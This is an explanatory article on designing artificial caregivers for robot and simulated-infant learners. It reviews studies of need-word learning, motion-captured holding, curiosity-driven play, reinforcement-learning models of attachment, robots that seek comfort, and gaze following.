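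Reachy has three needs: hunger, thirst and curiosity. Each is a variable that falls over time and rises when the robot gets a suitable object. The robot's motivation to satisfy a need is

m = d + d·s

where d is the gap between the variable and its best value, and s is the strength of any sight that promises to satisfy it. If d is 0.5 and there is no drink in view, the motivation to drink is 0.5. If a drink comes into view and s is 1, the motivation doubles.

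When one need outweighs the others, the robot says one of ten two-syllable words, chosen at random at first. The caregiver hears the word but can't see the needs, and hands over an object. If the object satisfies the need, the word gets a reward of +1 for that need and the robot makes a happy gesture. Otherwise the word gets −1 and the robot shows dissatisfaction. Lemhaouri and colleagues treat this as a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and gets its reward at once. The robot keeps a score for each of the 30 pairings of need and word. Hiding the needs matters because the robot would have no reason to speak if the caregiver could see them.

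The robot settled on one word per need after about 75 interactions. In the scores Lemhaouri and colleagues report, "maba" went with hunger, "waba" with thirst and "babe" with curiosity. These meanings developed as the robot repeated words that had worked and the caregiver learned what to hand over, rather than being fixed beforehand.

Lemhaouri and colleagues also varied the contingency of the caregiver's responses (whether they depend on the learner's babbling) and their contiguity (how soon they follow it). Either can occur without the other. A father might answer every babble ten seconds late, or a radio might happen to speak just after one. *Why Is Infant Language Learning Facilitated by Parental Responsiveness?* suggests that both help infants match words to the things they refer to.

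Contiguity matters because a simple machine learner attributes each reply to whatever it did last. Suppose the learner babbles every three seconds and its caregiver replies to each babble four seconds later. Each reply then arrives one second after the next babble, so the learner credits that babble instead of the one that prompted the reply.

The 2022 experiment doesn't test this, because its contiguous caregiver isn't faster. Instead, its guesses take into account how the robot's needs change over time, so it might not offer a drink to a robot that has just had one. The low-contingency caregiver picks objects at random and ignores both the word and the robot's reaction. Lemhaouri and colleagues report that contingency and contiguity can stabilise and speed up learning, but they show the effects only as curves, without figures for their size.

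The contingency result was almost guaranteed. With one object per need, a caregiver that chooses at random is right a third of the time, so the average reward is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 whatever the robot says. Caregivers that respond correctly 60% or 80% of the time would have been a more informative comparison.

The paper also doesn't make clear how much a person took part. It describes a human caregiver, but its results are averages over 100 repetitions, and the contingency curves run to the 200th interaction. A person would have had to take part in 20,000 handovers for one condition, so a program probably stood in.

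A follow-up, *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition* (2023), asked people to work out the robot's needs by trial and error. It found evidence that they learned more efficiently when the robot reacted differently to each satisfied need, and that this in turn helped the robot learn. Markelius, who worked on the study, writes that the pilot had six participants. A million ten-second exchanges with human caregivers would take almost 2,800 hours. Human caregivers also improve with practice, so each person can serve as a new caregiver only once.

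### Replaying a caregiver's movements

Motion capture makes it possible to use a person's recorded movements without involving the person in the training. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) uses it to give a simulated infant a caregiver with a body. The simulator builds on MIMo, the Multi-Modal Infant Model, which runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. MIMo's body is made of rigid capsules and other simple shapes, with two eye cameras and sensors for posture and balance. The newborn-sized version also has about 3,000 touch sensors, which are densest on the hands and feet.

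They built an adult woman from the same kinds of shape, using median measurements from a survey of US Army personnel. The program can resize her to match a particular person. To get her movements, they used infrared cameras to record an actor in a suit with 43 markers as she held and stroked a newborn-sized doll with markers on its head. In the simulator, weightless points follow the recorded paths and pull the caregiver's body along. Apart from the head markers, nothing drives the infant's body, so its pose depends on how the caregiver holds it.

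At each step of the simulation, MuJoCo lists which bodies are touching. The program picks out contacts with the infant's sensors and spreads each one over the nearby sensors to imitate soft skin. It then labels each contact by what touched the infant, which can be the infant itself, the caregiver or the environment. These labels matter because people process a touch differently depending on its source. But what touched the infant isn't always what caused the touch. When the caregiver's hold presses the infant's arm against its own chest, the program counts this as self-touch. Most of the self-touch in these recordings arose in roughly this way.

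In two of the eight recorded scenarios, the caregiver sways with the infant held close. In two she supports it on her shoulder, and in two she strokes its back. In the other two she lifts it to her chest or holds it away from her, face to face. No recording lasts more than 40 seconds, and the longest has 4,000 frames. If that one lasts the full 40 seconds, the eight total less than four minutes.

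Vaculinova and Hoffmann checked the simulated touches with body paint. They covered the actor's upper body in wet paint and had her hold the doll in three still poses. They compared the paint marks on the doll with the sensors that the same poses activated in the simulator. The simulator detected most of the touched areas, though not always in the right place. It largely missed touches to the head, partly because its sphere is a poor model of a baby's head and partly because the markers kept the head from settling into the caregiver's arms. Vaculinova and Hoffmann give no figure for the overlap, and the paint marks don't show the force or timing of a touch.

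The simulated infant touched itself at broadly similar rates to real babies in hand-coded video. But its hands mostly touched places where the caregiver's hold happened to press them, whereas real babies explore their own bodies.

The biggest limitation for training is that neither partner responds to the other. The infant is passive, and the caregiver would make the same movements even if the infant cried or reached for her face, so her contingency is zero. A learner in this simulator would be in much the same position as the infants who watched a replay of their mothers, except that it would never have met the live mother.

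A learner could still use the recordings to get used to the sight and feel of being held, and builders could use them as a control condition. Because the replay is exact, a builder can also change one thing at a time. When Vaculinova and Hoffmann replaced the newborn with a two-month-old, contact shifted from the legs towards the torso in several of the holds. They suggest that both bodies could eventually generate their own behaviour and respond to each other.

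### Scripts, fitted models and language models

A script is the simplest caregiver that responds. One rule might have the caregiver name the cup when the learner looks at it. Kovač and colleagues used scripted partners in their simulated rooms, and a Stanford group has built a scripted caregiver. The builder knows every rule and can set the contingency exactly. But a learner that practises for millions of steps may learn to exploit flaws in the rules. If the caregiver praises any babble the learner makes while facing it, the learner may stand still and babble.

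The builder of a fitted model uses recordings of real caregivers to estimate how likely each response is after each thing an infant does, and how long the response takes. Researchers have fitted models of this kind to recordings of gaze, and an abstract posted by CNRS, the French national research organisation, describes reward models for four types of caregiver feedback. But if the learner does something the recorded infants never did, such as spinning on the spot for an hour, the model has no relevant data and may respond strangely.

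Language models can respond to a much wider range of behaviour, as long as someone describes it to them in words. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) pairs a small learner model with a large teacher model and tests whether adjusting the teacher's turns to the learner's level helps. The paper reports that the learner became better at replying in context when reward models kept its output close to the teacher's demonstrations. One risk is that such a capable teacher will give the answer away. Speed is also a problem, since a million replies produced one at a time, at one second each, would take nearly twelve days.

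| Caregiver | What it responds to | Main cost | Can a builder repeat the experiment? | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Almost anything | Paid hours | No, because people tire and learn | Too few participants, inconsistent responses |
| Replayed motion | Nothing | Recording sessions | Yes, exactly | Looks attentive but ignores the learner |
| Script | Events its author foresaw | The author's time | Yes, with saved random seeds | The learner exploits a rule |
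| Fitted model | Behaviour like that in the recordings | Recording and labelling | Yes, with saved random seeds | Strange responses to unfamiliar behaviour |
| Language model | Most things put into words | Computing for each reply | Only with a stored copy and fixed settings | Slow replies, giving answers away |

A script is probably the best caregiver for a first experiment, because a builder who gets a poor result can check every rule. She can then try the trained learner with a few people, who will do things the script never did.

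### Settings to record

Two caregivers of the same type can behave very differently, so a builder should also record her caregiver's settings. Two important ones are the probability that the caregiver responds after the learner acts and the probability that it responds when the learner hasn't acted, because contingency is the difference between them. *Communication Begins with Conversation* says that more responding is generally better for infants, though a caregiver can also be too contingent. These settings may affect the learner's behaviour as well as its progress. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero studied a "baby" robot that changes how it asks for help depending on how responsive its caregiver is (*Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*). A builder who saw such a robot with only one caregiver might mistake this adaptation for a fixed trait.

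Late replies from a caregiver disrupt the feedback that infants rely on when learning to vocalise, according to *Before the First Word*, an article from ABAI, a behaviour analysts' association. In a simulation, the builder should measure delay in simulated time and pause the world while the artificial caregiver computes its reply. Otherwise, replies will arrive later on a slower computer.

A caregiver's responses can vary in timing and form. For example, it might reply after 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and choose among three ways of naming a cup. If it always responds the same way, the learner may learn only that signal and fail with the next caregiver. The builder should save the random seeds so she can reproduce the variation.

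The last setting is whether the caregiver has needs of its own. Kismet and Reachy had needs, but their caregivers had none that the robots could meet. A learner can't serve a partner that has no needs, so the builder of such a caregiver could measure the learner's sensitivity but not its fit. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a system by Yoshida and Man in which both agents have an energy level. Each agent expresses its level and reads its partner's, and sharing changes both. A caregiver built this way would give the learner something to help with. The builder would need to record how fast the caregiver's energy runs down, what the learner can do about it, and whether the caregiver stops responding when its energy is low.

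## Why the learner engages with its caregiver

Even a very responsive caregiver can't help a learner that ignores it. A builder could reward the learner for staying close, but the learner might then stand beside the caregiver and do nothing else. A curious learner may instead seek out its caregiver because the caregiver makes new things happen. A learner that can become distressed may come back because the caregiver calms it.

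### Three games in a simulated room

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) tested curiosity in a simulated room that contains an infant agent, a caregiver and two balls. At each time step, the infant picks one of 13 actions, which let it turn, move forwards or backwards, or bend its two arms at the shoulder and elbow. It observes only what lies within 120 degrees in front of it, as positions and speeds rather than images. The room resets after each episode of 2,000 steps, or 200 simulated seconds.

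The caregiver follows a script. It starts each episode by watching the infant, and does nothing else unless the infant points. The infant points by facing something with one arm straight out in front for five steps (half a second). If it points at the caregiver, they play hide and seek. The caregiver walks behind the infant, waits until the infant looks at it, and then moves behind the infant again. If the infant points at the pink ball, the caregiver fetches it, waits for the infant to look, and rolls it over. If the infant points at the green ball, the caregiver repeatedly throws it around the room, whether or not the infant is watching. Each game lasts until the end of the episode.

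The infant gets no external reward for playing. It gets only intrinsic reward, which it generates itself, for example when it meets something new. It also has a world model, a network with a memory that estimates where everything in the room is, including things out of view. Doyle and colleagues compared four kinds of intrinsic reward.

Prediction error rewards the infant for surprises. The reward is Σ(ô − o)², where ô is the world model's prediction and o is what the infant then observed, so it grows as the prediction gets worse.

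Disagreement rewards the infant for uncertainty about what it will observe next. Ten small networks each predict the next observation, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. When the infant bends its elbow, which it has done many thousands of times, the networks make nearly the same prediction and the reward is close to zero. The reward is high when it watches a ball in flight, because it has hardly ever seen one and the predictions differ.

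The novelty reward uses random network distillation, which needs no world model. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list. The second network makes large errors on observations unlike those it was trained on, so its error serves as a measure of novelty.

Learning progress rewards the learner for improving its world model. The reward is the error of an older version of the model minus the error of the current one. The older version is a copy from a fixed number of steps ago in δ-progress, and a slowly updated average of past versions in γ-progress.

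### Which learners started games

For each reward, Doyle and colleagues trained three infants that differed only in their random seeds. Each infant trained for 20 million steps, which is 10,000 episodes or about 23 days of simulated time. The table shows the share of episodes in which the infants started each game.

| Infant's reward | Hide and seek | Rolling the pink ball | Throwing the green ball | Any game |
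|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30% | 9% | 0% | 39% |
| Prediction error | 7% | 64% | 2% | 73% |
| Disagreement | 38% | 35% | 14% | 87% |
| Novelty | 15% | 53% | 23% | 91% |
| Learning progress (δ) | 23% | 14% | 4% | 42% |
| Learning progress (γ) | 7% | 3% | 4% | 14% |

The baseline is an infant that acts at random, which starts a game in 39% of episodes because it sometimes holds the pointing pose by accident. Disagreement and novelty both did far better, but with three infants each, the gap between 87% and 91% is too small to rank them. δ-progress did about as well as the baseline. γ-progress did much worse, so some kinds of curiosity can lead a learner away from its caregiver.

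Disagreement and novelty also led the infants to move around more. Doyle and colleagues scored how evenly each infant spread its time over the room, with 100 being perfectly even. The disagreement infants scored 93 and the novelty infants 87, while the others scored 45 or less. But the novelty infants divided their time among the games in fairly stable proportions, while the disagreement infants kept changing theirs.

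The prediction-error infants played often, but they chose the pink ball nearly nine times in ten. Once the caregiver had rolled it over, they spent most of the game knocking it back and forth between their own arms. Small differences in how the ball hits a moving arm presumably greatly change where it goes, and the world model kept predicting these collisions badly despite all the infant's practice. The reward depends on the size of the error, not on whether the infant can reduce it, so hitting the ball kept producing reward. Researchers call this the white-noise problem, because an agent with this reward might also watch television static forever.

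A reward based on disagreement is less prone to this. When ten networks train on the same unpredictable collisions, their predictions tend to converge on the same average. That average is still wrong, but the networks no longer disagree, so the reward falls and the infant moves on.

Playing with the caregiver also seems to have improved the infants' world models. Doyle and colleagues tested each model on short stretches of experience from all the other infants. Models from the disagreement and novelty infants made significantly smaller errors than those from the random, prediction-error and γ-progress infants. But playing wasn't the only way to improve a model, because the δ-progress models also predicted well even though those infants had started games in only 42% of episodes.

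Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity alone, without a special social reward. The result is narrower than this may suggest, because the caregiver's script never changes and one half-second pose starts a game that lasts for the rest of the episode. A machine that launched balls when the infant pointed at it might have attracted the infant just as well. The caregiver also needs nothing from the infant, so the experiment can't measure how well the infant fits its behavior to a caregiver's needs.

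### When the caregiver responds less often

In another experiment, Doyle and colleagues made the caregiver less reliable by setting its probability of responding at 1%, 5%, 20%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They trained infants with the disagreement reward for 10 million steps. The program randomly selected once per episode whether the caregiver would respond, so a caregiver set at 20% answered pointing normally in a fifth of the episodes and ignored it completely in the rest. Because the caregiver never started a game unprompted, this probability was also its contingency.

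They then tested all the world models on two sets of recordings. One came from infants whose caregivers had responded in 95% or 99% of episodes, and the other from infants whose caregivers had responded in 1% or 5%. They counted errors about the infant's own body separately from errors about the balls and the caregiver.

In the recordings with responsive caregivers, the balls and the caregiver were harder to predict because they moved more. Infants whose own caregivers had been responsive predicted them better in these recordings and slightly worse in the recordings with unresponsive caregivers, but the loss was much smaller than the gain. The infant's own body was harder to predict in the recordings with unresponsive caregivers, because the infants in those recordings had nothing else to explore and mostly explored their own movements.

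Infants with responsive caregivers could be expected to do somewhat better on the harder recordings, because those recordings were full of the kind of events they had trained on. The more informative result is that they were only slightly worse at predicting a quieter room.

The experiment doesn't show that contingency itself caused the benefit. The unresponsive caregiver mostly stood still, so its infant also saw far fewer flying balls. A better comparison would be a caregiver that starts as many games as the responsive one, but at random moments. If infants with that caregiver learned equally good world models, this would suggest that the benefit came from the caregiver's activity rather than its responsiveness.

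### Is curiosity enough?

In Doyle and colleagues' room, the caregiver was by far the most interesting thing, but other curious learners have found plenty to do without one. *Baby Sophia* (2025) describes an agent in a simulated infant body that earned only intrinsic rewards and learned to touch itself across its body and watch its own hands. Its designers helped by compressing thousands of touch signals into a simpler map of the body and by training it in two stages. A builder therefore can't assume that curiosity will lead a learner to engage with its caregiver.

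A more direct challenge comes from *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that simulated perceptual crossing, a game in which two players touch along an invisible line. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning with several intrinsic rewards. They used curiosity about the other player to represent a drive to understand. They also rewarded imitation, influencing the other player and being influenced by it, and anticipating its moves sooner than an agent could react to them, to represent a drive to be understood. Agents with curiosity alone developed no preference for social interaction, but agents with rewards for understanding each other did.

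The two studies are compatible. Doyle and colleagues never offered their infants an equally lively alternative to the caregiver, so the infants may have preferred the games without preferring a partner. In perceptual crossing, a player perceives its partner only as a series of touches, and these alone have to hold a curious player's interest. Fernando and colleagues also found that the added rewards could help agents cooperate when only one of them received an outside reward, which depended on what the other did. The other agent gained nothing from the task itself, so its cooperation is closer to serving a partner than anything in the ball games.

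Work on people suggests other changes to the curiosity reward. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, an open-ended game world. They calculated how people's behaviour related to three possible goals: entropy (the variety of situations a player reaches), information gain (how much the player learns) and empowerment (how much the player's actions can affect what happens next). Only entropy and empowerment were consistently linked to how far people progressed in exploring. Empowerment might suit a learner with a caregiver particularly well, since a responsive caregiver lets a weak infant have much larger effects than it could alone. Nobody in the study had a caregiver, so this remains to be tested.

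A caregiver's response may also be rewarding in itself. *Burstiness and interpersonal foraging between human infants and caregivers* (2025) describes short experiments in which adults responded contingently to infants' sounds, after which the infants vocalised more. When adults responded selectively to sounds with only vowels, or to sounds with both vowels and consonants, infants made more of whichever kind got a response. Everyday recordings are harder to interpret because infants tend to vocalise in bursts, so an adult who speaks during a burst may appear to have caused the infant's next sound.

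### Attachment and distress

Attachment theory gives a different reason for staying near a caregiver. John Bowlby, who developed the theory with Mary Ainsworth, held that infants use a caregiver as a secure base. They explore, and come back when frightened. In Ainsworth's Strange Situation test, researchers separate a child of about one year from the caregiver, expose the child to a stranger, and record how the child reacts when the caregiver returns. A securely attached child is upset by the separation but accepts comfort. An avoidant child may show no distress when the caregiver leaves, and an anxious-resistant child may be hard to comfort at the reunion. A disorganised child shows no clear strategy.

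Psychologists disagree about where these attachment styles come from. Some emphasise how sensitively the caregiver responds, and others the child's temperament, such as how easily the child becomes upset. Researchers can't test this by assigning babies to harsh or inconsistent parents, so Zhou, Doyle and colleagues varied both factors in a simulation (*Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning*, 2025).

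The world is a row of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and the caregiver always stays in cell 0. At each step the infant moves left, moves right or stays where it is. The infant is either happy or distressed. A happy infant in cell x has probability h(x) of meeting a hazard, which makes it distressed. A distressed infant has a fixed probability, p, of calming itself at each step. In cell 0, the caregiver's comfort immediately ends distress, and its punishment immediately causes it.

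The infant's reward at each step is

R = α·R_env + (1 − α)·R_social

R_env is β·E(x) when the infant is happy and (1 − β)·D(d) when it is distressed. E(x) is the reward for exploring cell x, and D(d) is a negative reward for having been distressed for d steps. R_social is zero outside cell 0. Inside it, the infant gets +1 if the caregiver comforts it while it is distressed, −1 if the caregiver punishes it, and 0 if the caregiver ignores it. The weight α sets how much the infant values its surroundings relative to its caregiver, and β sets how much it values exploration relative to avoiding distress.

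E(x) and h(x) are both proportional to x + e^(0.4x), scaled to reach 1 in cell 9, so the more rewarding cells are also more dangerous. Both values are about 0.05 in cell 1, 0.14 in cell 3 and 0.51 in cell 7. The penalty per step for distress is proportional to d + e^(0.2d). It rises slowly at first, to about 0.04 after 10 steps and 0.17 after 20, then reaches its maximum of 1 after 30.

There are three caregivers. One always comforts the infant and another always punishes it. The third is inconsistent, and at each step has a 10% chance of comforting the infant and a 90% chance of ignoring it. The infant learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the total future reward it expects from each action in each situation. After every step it corrects one entry:

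Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, and s′ the next situation. The learning rate η sets the size of the correction, and γ, which discounts later rewards, is 0.99. Each infant trained for 10,000 episodes of 500 steps.

### Waiting or walking back

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues set α and β to 0.5 and paired each of the three caregivers with nine values of p, from 0.02 to 0.2. They trained ten infants for each of the 27 combinations and recorded each infant's average position when happy and when distressed.

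A distressed infant can wait until it calms down on its own or walk back to the caregiver. Its chance of calming down alone is p = 0.05 at each step, so waiting takes 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average. From cell 3, going back to a reliable caregiver takes about 4 steps, 3 to get there and 1 to be comforted. With the inconsistent caregiver, an infant in cell 0 has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 of becoming happy at each step, so it waits there about 7 steps and needs about 10 in all. These figures for going back ignore the chance of recovering on the way. The infant should therefore go back, whichever caregiver it has.

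With p = 0.2, an infant that waits calms down in 5 steps on average. An infant in cell 7 does better to stay where it is, because it would need 7 steps just to reach the caregiver and has a 79% chance of calming down during the walk.

The penalty for distress rises so steeply that p matters even more than these waiting times suggest. The table below shows the total penalty over an average wait, before weighting.

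| Chance of calming down at each step (p) | Average wait | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 steps | 31 |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 6.2 |
| 0.10 | 10 steps | 1.1 |
| 0.20 | 5 steps | 0.13 |

The benefit of exploring is simpler to calculate, because E(x) and h(x) are the same function. Wherever an infant goes, it collects an average of 1 unit of exploration reward between recovering from one fright and having the next. In cell 3 it receives 0.14 per step for about 7 steps, and in cell 9 it receives 1 in a single step. Going further out only makes the frights come sooner. The infant should therefore go far out if a fright subtracts less than 1 unit of reward, and stay close if it subtracts more. For an infant that waits out its distress, the break-even value of p is about 0.10. Zhou and colleagues' infants divided into two groups at about 0.09, and discounting later rewards would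 lower the calculated value slightly.

Infants above 0.09 stayed between cells 5 and 9 whether happy or distressed, and their caregivers made little difference. This group doesn't match any of the classic attachment styles.

Infants below 0.09 did depend on their caregivers. With a comforting caregiver, they explored and came back when distressed, much like securely attached children. Comfort worked at once and they could leave again, so their average position was about the same whether they were happy or distressed. With an inconsistent caregiver, they behaved much the same way but had to wait in cell 0 for comfort, so their average position when distressed was closer to the caregiver. Zhou and colleagues liken these infants to anxious children. With a punishing caregiver, infants explored little, to avoid hazards, and kept away from the caregiver when distressed because going back would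 only have prolonged the distress. This resembles avoidant attachment.

The simulated infant only partly resembles an anxious-resistant child. Such a child may remain upset even when the caregiver tries to comfort her, whereas comfort in the simulation always works. The simulated infant spends a long time near its caregiver because the caregiver usually ignores it.

An observer often couldn't have told from an infant's average position which kind of caregiver it had. Some infants with comforting caregivers had the same average positions as infants with inconsistent ones, because going back was the best choice for both. Infants that calmed down easily could have the same positions with all three kinds of caregiver, because they rarely visited the caregiver. A builder who sees a learner exploring confidently therefore can't conclude that its caregiver has been helpful. A better test would be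 to put a distressed learner in cell 1, where comfort is a step away, and see whether it moves towards the caregiver.

### Changing the infant's temperament

In their second experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied what the infants valued. They set α and β each to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and p to 0.02 or 0.2. They again used all three caregivers and ten infants per combination, for 540 infants in total.

Raising β, which gives exploration more weight and distress less, made most infants go further from the caregiver. Lowering it to 0.2 produced a new group, among infants with an inconsistent caregiver and p = 0.02, that hardly left cell 0. At p = 0.02 an infant takes 50 steps on average to calm down alone, and at β = 0.2 distress has four times the weight of exploration, so the risk of distress outweighed anything the infant could gain by going further out. Zhou and colleagues connect this with the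 view that easily upset infants may stay close to a caregiver for comfort.

Temperament mostly didn't change which group an infant fell into, though. This may be due to the choice of p. When p is 0.2, exploring is worth having to wait out a fright at all three values of β, and when p is 0.02, it isn't worth it at any of them. With p nearer 0.1, β would have been more likely to change an infant's strategy.

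Changing α had no clear effect on where the infants went. This contradicts the idea that infants who care less about social reward will become more avoidant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that social rewards may matter little in their simulation, but their equations allow another explanation. For each fright, an infant with a reliable caregiver collects about one unit of exploration reward and one unit of comfort. Changing α changes the value of each of these rounds, but the infant still does best at the distance that fits the most rounds into an episode. An infant that never visits its caregiver gets no social reward, so α only scales its rewards up or down.

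With both weights at 0.5, comfort adds 0.5 to the reward and four steps of distress subtract only about 0.01, so an infant with a reliable caregiver gains reward overall from being frightened. Anyone reusing these rewards should check that the learner isn't walking into hazards to be comforted. Removing the bonus for comfort might prevent this, since comfort would then only end the distress.

Other models make different assumptions about what ties an infant to its caregiver. *Does Infantile Attachment Require Intrinsic Reward?* (Zhou, Cross and colleagues, 2024) compares simulated infants rewarded only by the caregiver and the environment with infants that also have an intrinsic reward for staying close. The external rewards alone were enough to produce behaviour like attachment. Adding the intrinsic reward made some of the overall behaviour more realistic but distorted the patterns within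 subgroups. *A computational perspective on social attachment* (Chumbley and Steinhoff, 2019) treats an attachment style as a general tendency to approach or avoid people. In this model, a child learns how much reward or punishment to expect from others, and this expectation triggers unlearned social instincts. The model covers how the child learns about the caregiver but leaves out the trade-off with exploration.

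### Robots that ask for comfort

Researchers had already experimented with physical robots that a person could comfort. In Hiolle and Cañamero's *Why should you care?* (2008), a robot explores its surroundings and tries to learn what it perceives. Its "arousal" rises when its neural networks fail to settle on stable patterns, and high arousal makes it look for its caretaker.

Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues (2012), in *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions*, put a Sony Aibo robot dog on a play mat with colourful toys. When its arousal was low, the robot turned to find something new. At medium arousal it stayed still and learned, and when arousal remained high it moved its head to look for a person. Stroking it or showing it a face lowered its arousal. In ten runs, an experimenter responded every time the robot looked for a person. In another ten,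 the experimenter only gave it a few strokes at the start. Each run lasted ten minutes.

The robot learned the mat better when the experimenter answered its calls, with an average recall error of 0.35, against 0.65 when the experimenter mostly ignored it. This was partly because the ignored robot spent so much time searching for a person. While searching, it saw less of the mat and had to learn the view above the mat as well. Hiolle and colleagues add that the result depended on their slow-learning networks, which need to see a pattern repeatedly, and that a faster method wouldn't have produced it. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring a robot wastes its time if it stops work to call for help, but it is weaker evidence that comfort itself improves learning.

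In the next experiment, 21 adults at the Science Museum in London spent three minutes with each of two versions of the robot. The "needy" version called often, and the effect of comforting it wore off quickly. The "independent" version became aroused more slowly and stayed calm for longer. Half of the adults started with the needy version, and all of them rated both on five-point scales. They enjoyed the needy robot more (3.85 against 2.71) and found it much easier to interact with (3.45 against 2.09). They also said they were more willing to help it (3.56 against 3.00), but the robot's sensors recorded no significant difference in how much they touched it. The needy robot also reacted faster, so people may have liked its quick reactions more than its need for help. Museum visitors who agree to play with a robot dog are probably also more enthusiastic than most people.

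In their 2014 study, Hiolle and colleagues used a humanoid Nao robot that stepped sideways along a table of toys. They replaced the person with a program that provided comfort one second after every request. If Stim is how unfamiliar the current view is and Comf is the comfort still in effect, arousal changes as follows:

Ar(t) = [τ·Ar(t−1) + Stim(t)] / (τ + 1), when Comf is 0.1 or less

Ar(t) = Ar(t−1) − a·Comf(t), when Comf is above 0.1

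The constants τ and a set how quickly arousal changes. The robot moves on when arousal is below 0.4, stays and learns when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and looks for a person when it is above 0.6. When nobody is comforting the robot, its comfort falls at each step to 70% of its previous value in the needy version and 95% in the independent one. A step takes about 0.3 seconds, so comfort that starts at 1 lasts about 2 seconds in the needy robot and about 13 in the independent one.

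Each version had ten runs with a few objects on the table and ten with many. With few objects, both walked along the table at about the same pace, although the needy robot asked for comfort far more often. On the crowded table, the independent robot took about 140 seconds to cover the table twice and the needy one about 170. Hiolle and colleagues conclude that the independent robot explored more and the needy robot learned more. They have direct evidence for the difference in exploration, but they infer the difference in learning from the needy robot's longer stops and the fall in its arousal during them. They didn't report a later test of what each robot could recognise.

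They also built a version of the robot that changed its own neediness. It estimated how responsive its caregiver was from whether its requests brought comfort. The higher this estimate, the faster comfort wore off. The experimenter played the caregiver in five runs. In the run they describe in detail, the experimenter answered every request for about 150 seconds and then stopped. The robot had been getting needier, but after two failed requests it became more independent, and the next time the experimenter comforted it, the comfort lasted longer.

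Hiolle and colleagues wrote a rule into this robot's equations that makes it more independent when its caregiver is unresponsive, whereas Zhou and colleagues' infants had to learn when going back was worthwhile. A built-in rule lets a robot adapt within minutes, which matters when a person is providing the comfort. But it also fixes the response to neglect in advance, so a robot that gets no answer because its caregiver has briefly left the room will start to ask for less help, even if it still needs it.

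## Teaching gaze, pointing and turn-taking in steps

A learner that stays near its caregiver still has to work out what the caregiver's looks and gestures mean. Simulated learners have picked up gaze following without being programmed to turn their heads whenever the caregiver turns hers. They learned it because caregivers tend to look at things worth seeing.

### Why looking where the caregiver looks pays off

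In 1994 the psychologists Moore and Corkum suggested that infants follow an adult's gaze because they learn that it predicts where something interesting will be. In *Gaze following* (2006), Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues used a simulation to test whether reward could produce this learning.

An infant agent and a caregiver face each other, surrounded by ten regions of space. One region at a time holds something interesting, such as a toy. The toy stays put for at least four steps of about a quarter of a second each, then has a 50% chance of moving at each step. When it moves, the caregiver looks at its new location 75% of the time and somewhere else at random otherwise.

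The infant's reward starts at 1 when it looks at the toy or the caregiver, and is 0 for an empty region. The reward fades as the infant keeps looking:

reward = R·h₀·e^(−βt)

R is the starting reward, h₀ is how fresh the sight was when the infant turned to it (from 0 to 1), t is the time since then, and β is set to 1. The reward for a completely fresh sight therefore falls to 37% of its starting value after one unit of time and 14% after two. It recovers while the infant looks elsewhere. Without this fading, which psychologists call habituation, the infant would get the most reward by staring at the caregiver forever.

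Two small learning systems control where the infant looks. One decides when to look away, and the other decides where to look next. The second system's only input is the direction of the caregiver's head, which is available only while the infant is looking at her. It distinguishes 12 situations (ten head directions, the caregiver facing the infant, and direction unknown) and has 11 choices (ten regions and the caregiver), so it has 132 values to learn. Both systems use SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates each value using the action the learner takes next instead of the best one available.

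The infant finds the toy one time in ten if it looks from the caregiver to a random region, and about three times in four if it looks where she is looking. That difference is enough to teach it to follow her gaze without a direct reward for doing so.

In 15 runs, the infants first learned to keep looking back at the caregiver, then slowly learned which region went with each head direction. They still learned with several toys present, but more slowly. An infant that happened to find a toy where the caregiver wasn't looking could temporarily learn a wrong association.

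The caregiver in this simulation never responds to the infant, so the infant could have learned just as well from a wide enough recording, provided it could choose where in the picture to look. Gaze following is therefore weak evidence that a learner needs a live partner, although Triesch and colleagues mention later models in which learning was fastest when the caregiver's behaviour suited the infant.

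Their model also gives the same result for a caregiver who looks at the toy 75% of the time as for one who always looks at it but whose head direction the infant often misreads. If a learner is slow to follow gaze, its builder should therefore check the learner's vision before changing the caregiver.

One weakness is that the simulated infant learns each head direction separately, without using the fact that neighbouring directions lead to neighbouring places. It could learn to look away from the caregiver's target as easily as towards it. Real infants may differ. In a 1998 experiment, Corkum and Moore trained eight-month-olds to follow an adult's gaze by showing them something interesting when they did, but found it harder to train infants to look the opposite way. Triesch and colleagues reply that a turning head may draw an infant's eyes in the same direction, which would make the opposite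 response harder to learn even if the rest of gaze following is learned.

Several objects may lie in the direction a head is facing. Lau and Triesch (2004), in *Learning gaze following in space*, addressed this problem with a model that links head poses to positions in space and uses depth perception to choose among them.

Another group in San Diego, which included Triesch, replaced the invented caregiver with one based on real behaviour. The researchers filmed caregivers at home playing with infants in tray chairs, using toys the researchers supplied. They coded the recordings frame by frame and used the codes to drive a caregiver in a 3D simulation. The simulated caregiver was likely to move from one action to another if real caregivers often did so, according to *Infant social modeling*, published by IGERT, a US programme for training graduate students. The infant agent received images,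 so it had to use computer vision to find the caregiver's head and estimate its direction.

This infant also learned to follow gaze. According to IGERT's *3D simulation of infant/caregiver interaction*, it learned that looking towards the caregiver was more interesting than looking the opposite way. Neither summary gives a success rate. The result suggests that caregivers' ordinary behaviour is regular enough to learn from, but it doesn't show how quickly a learner can do so.

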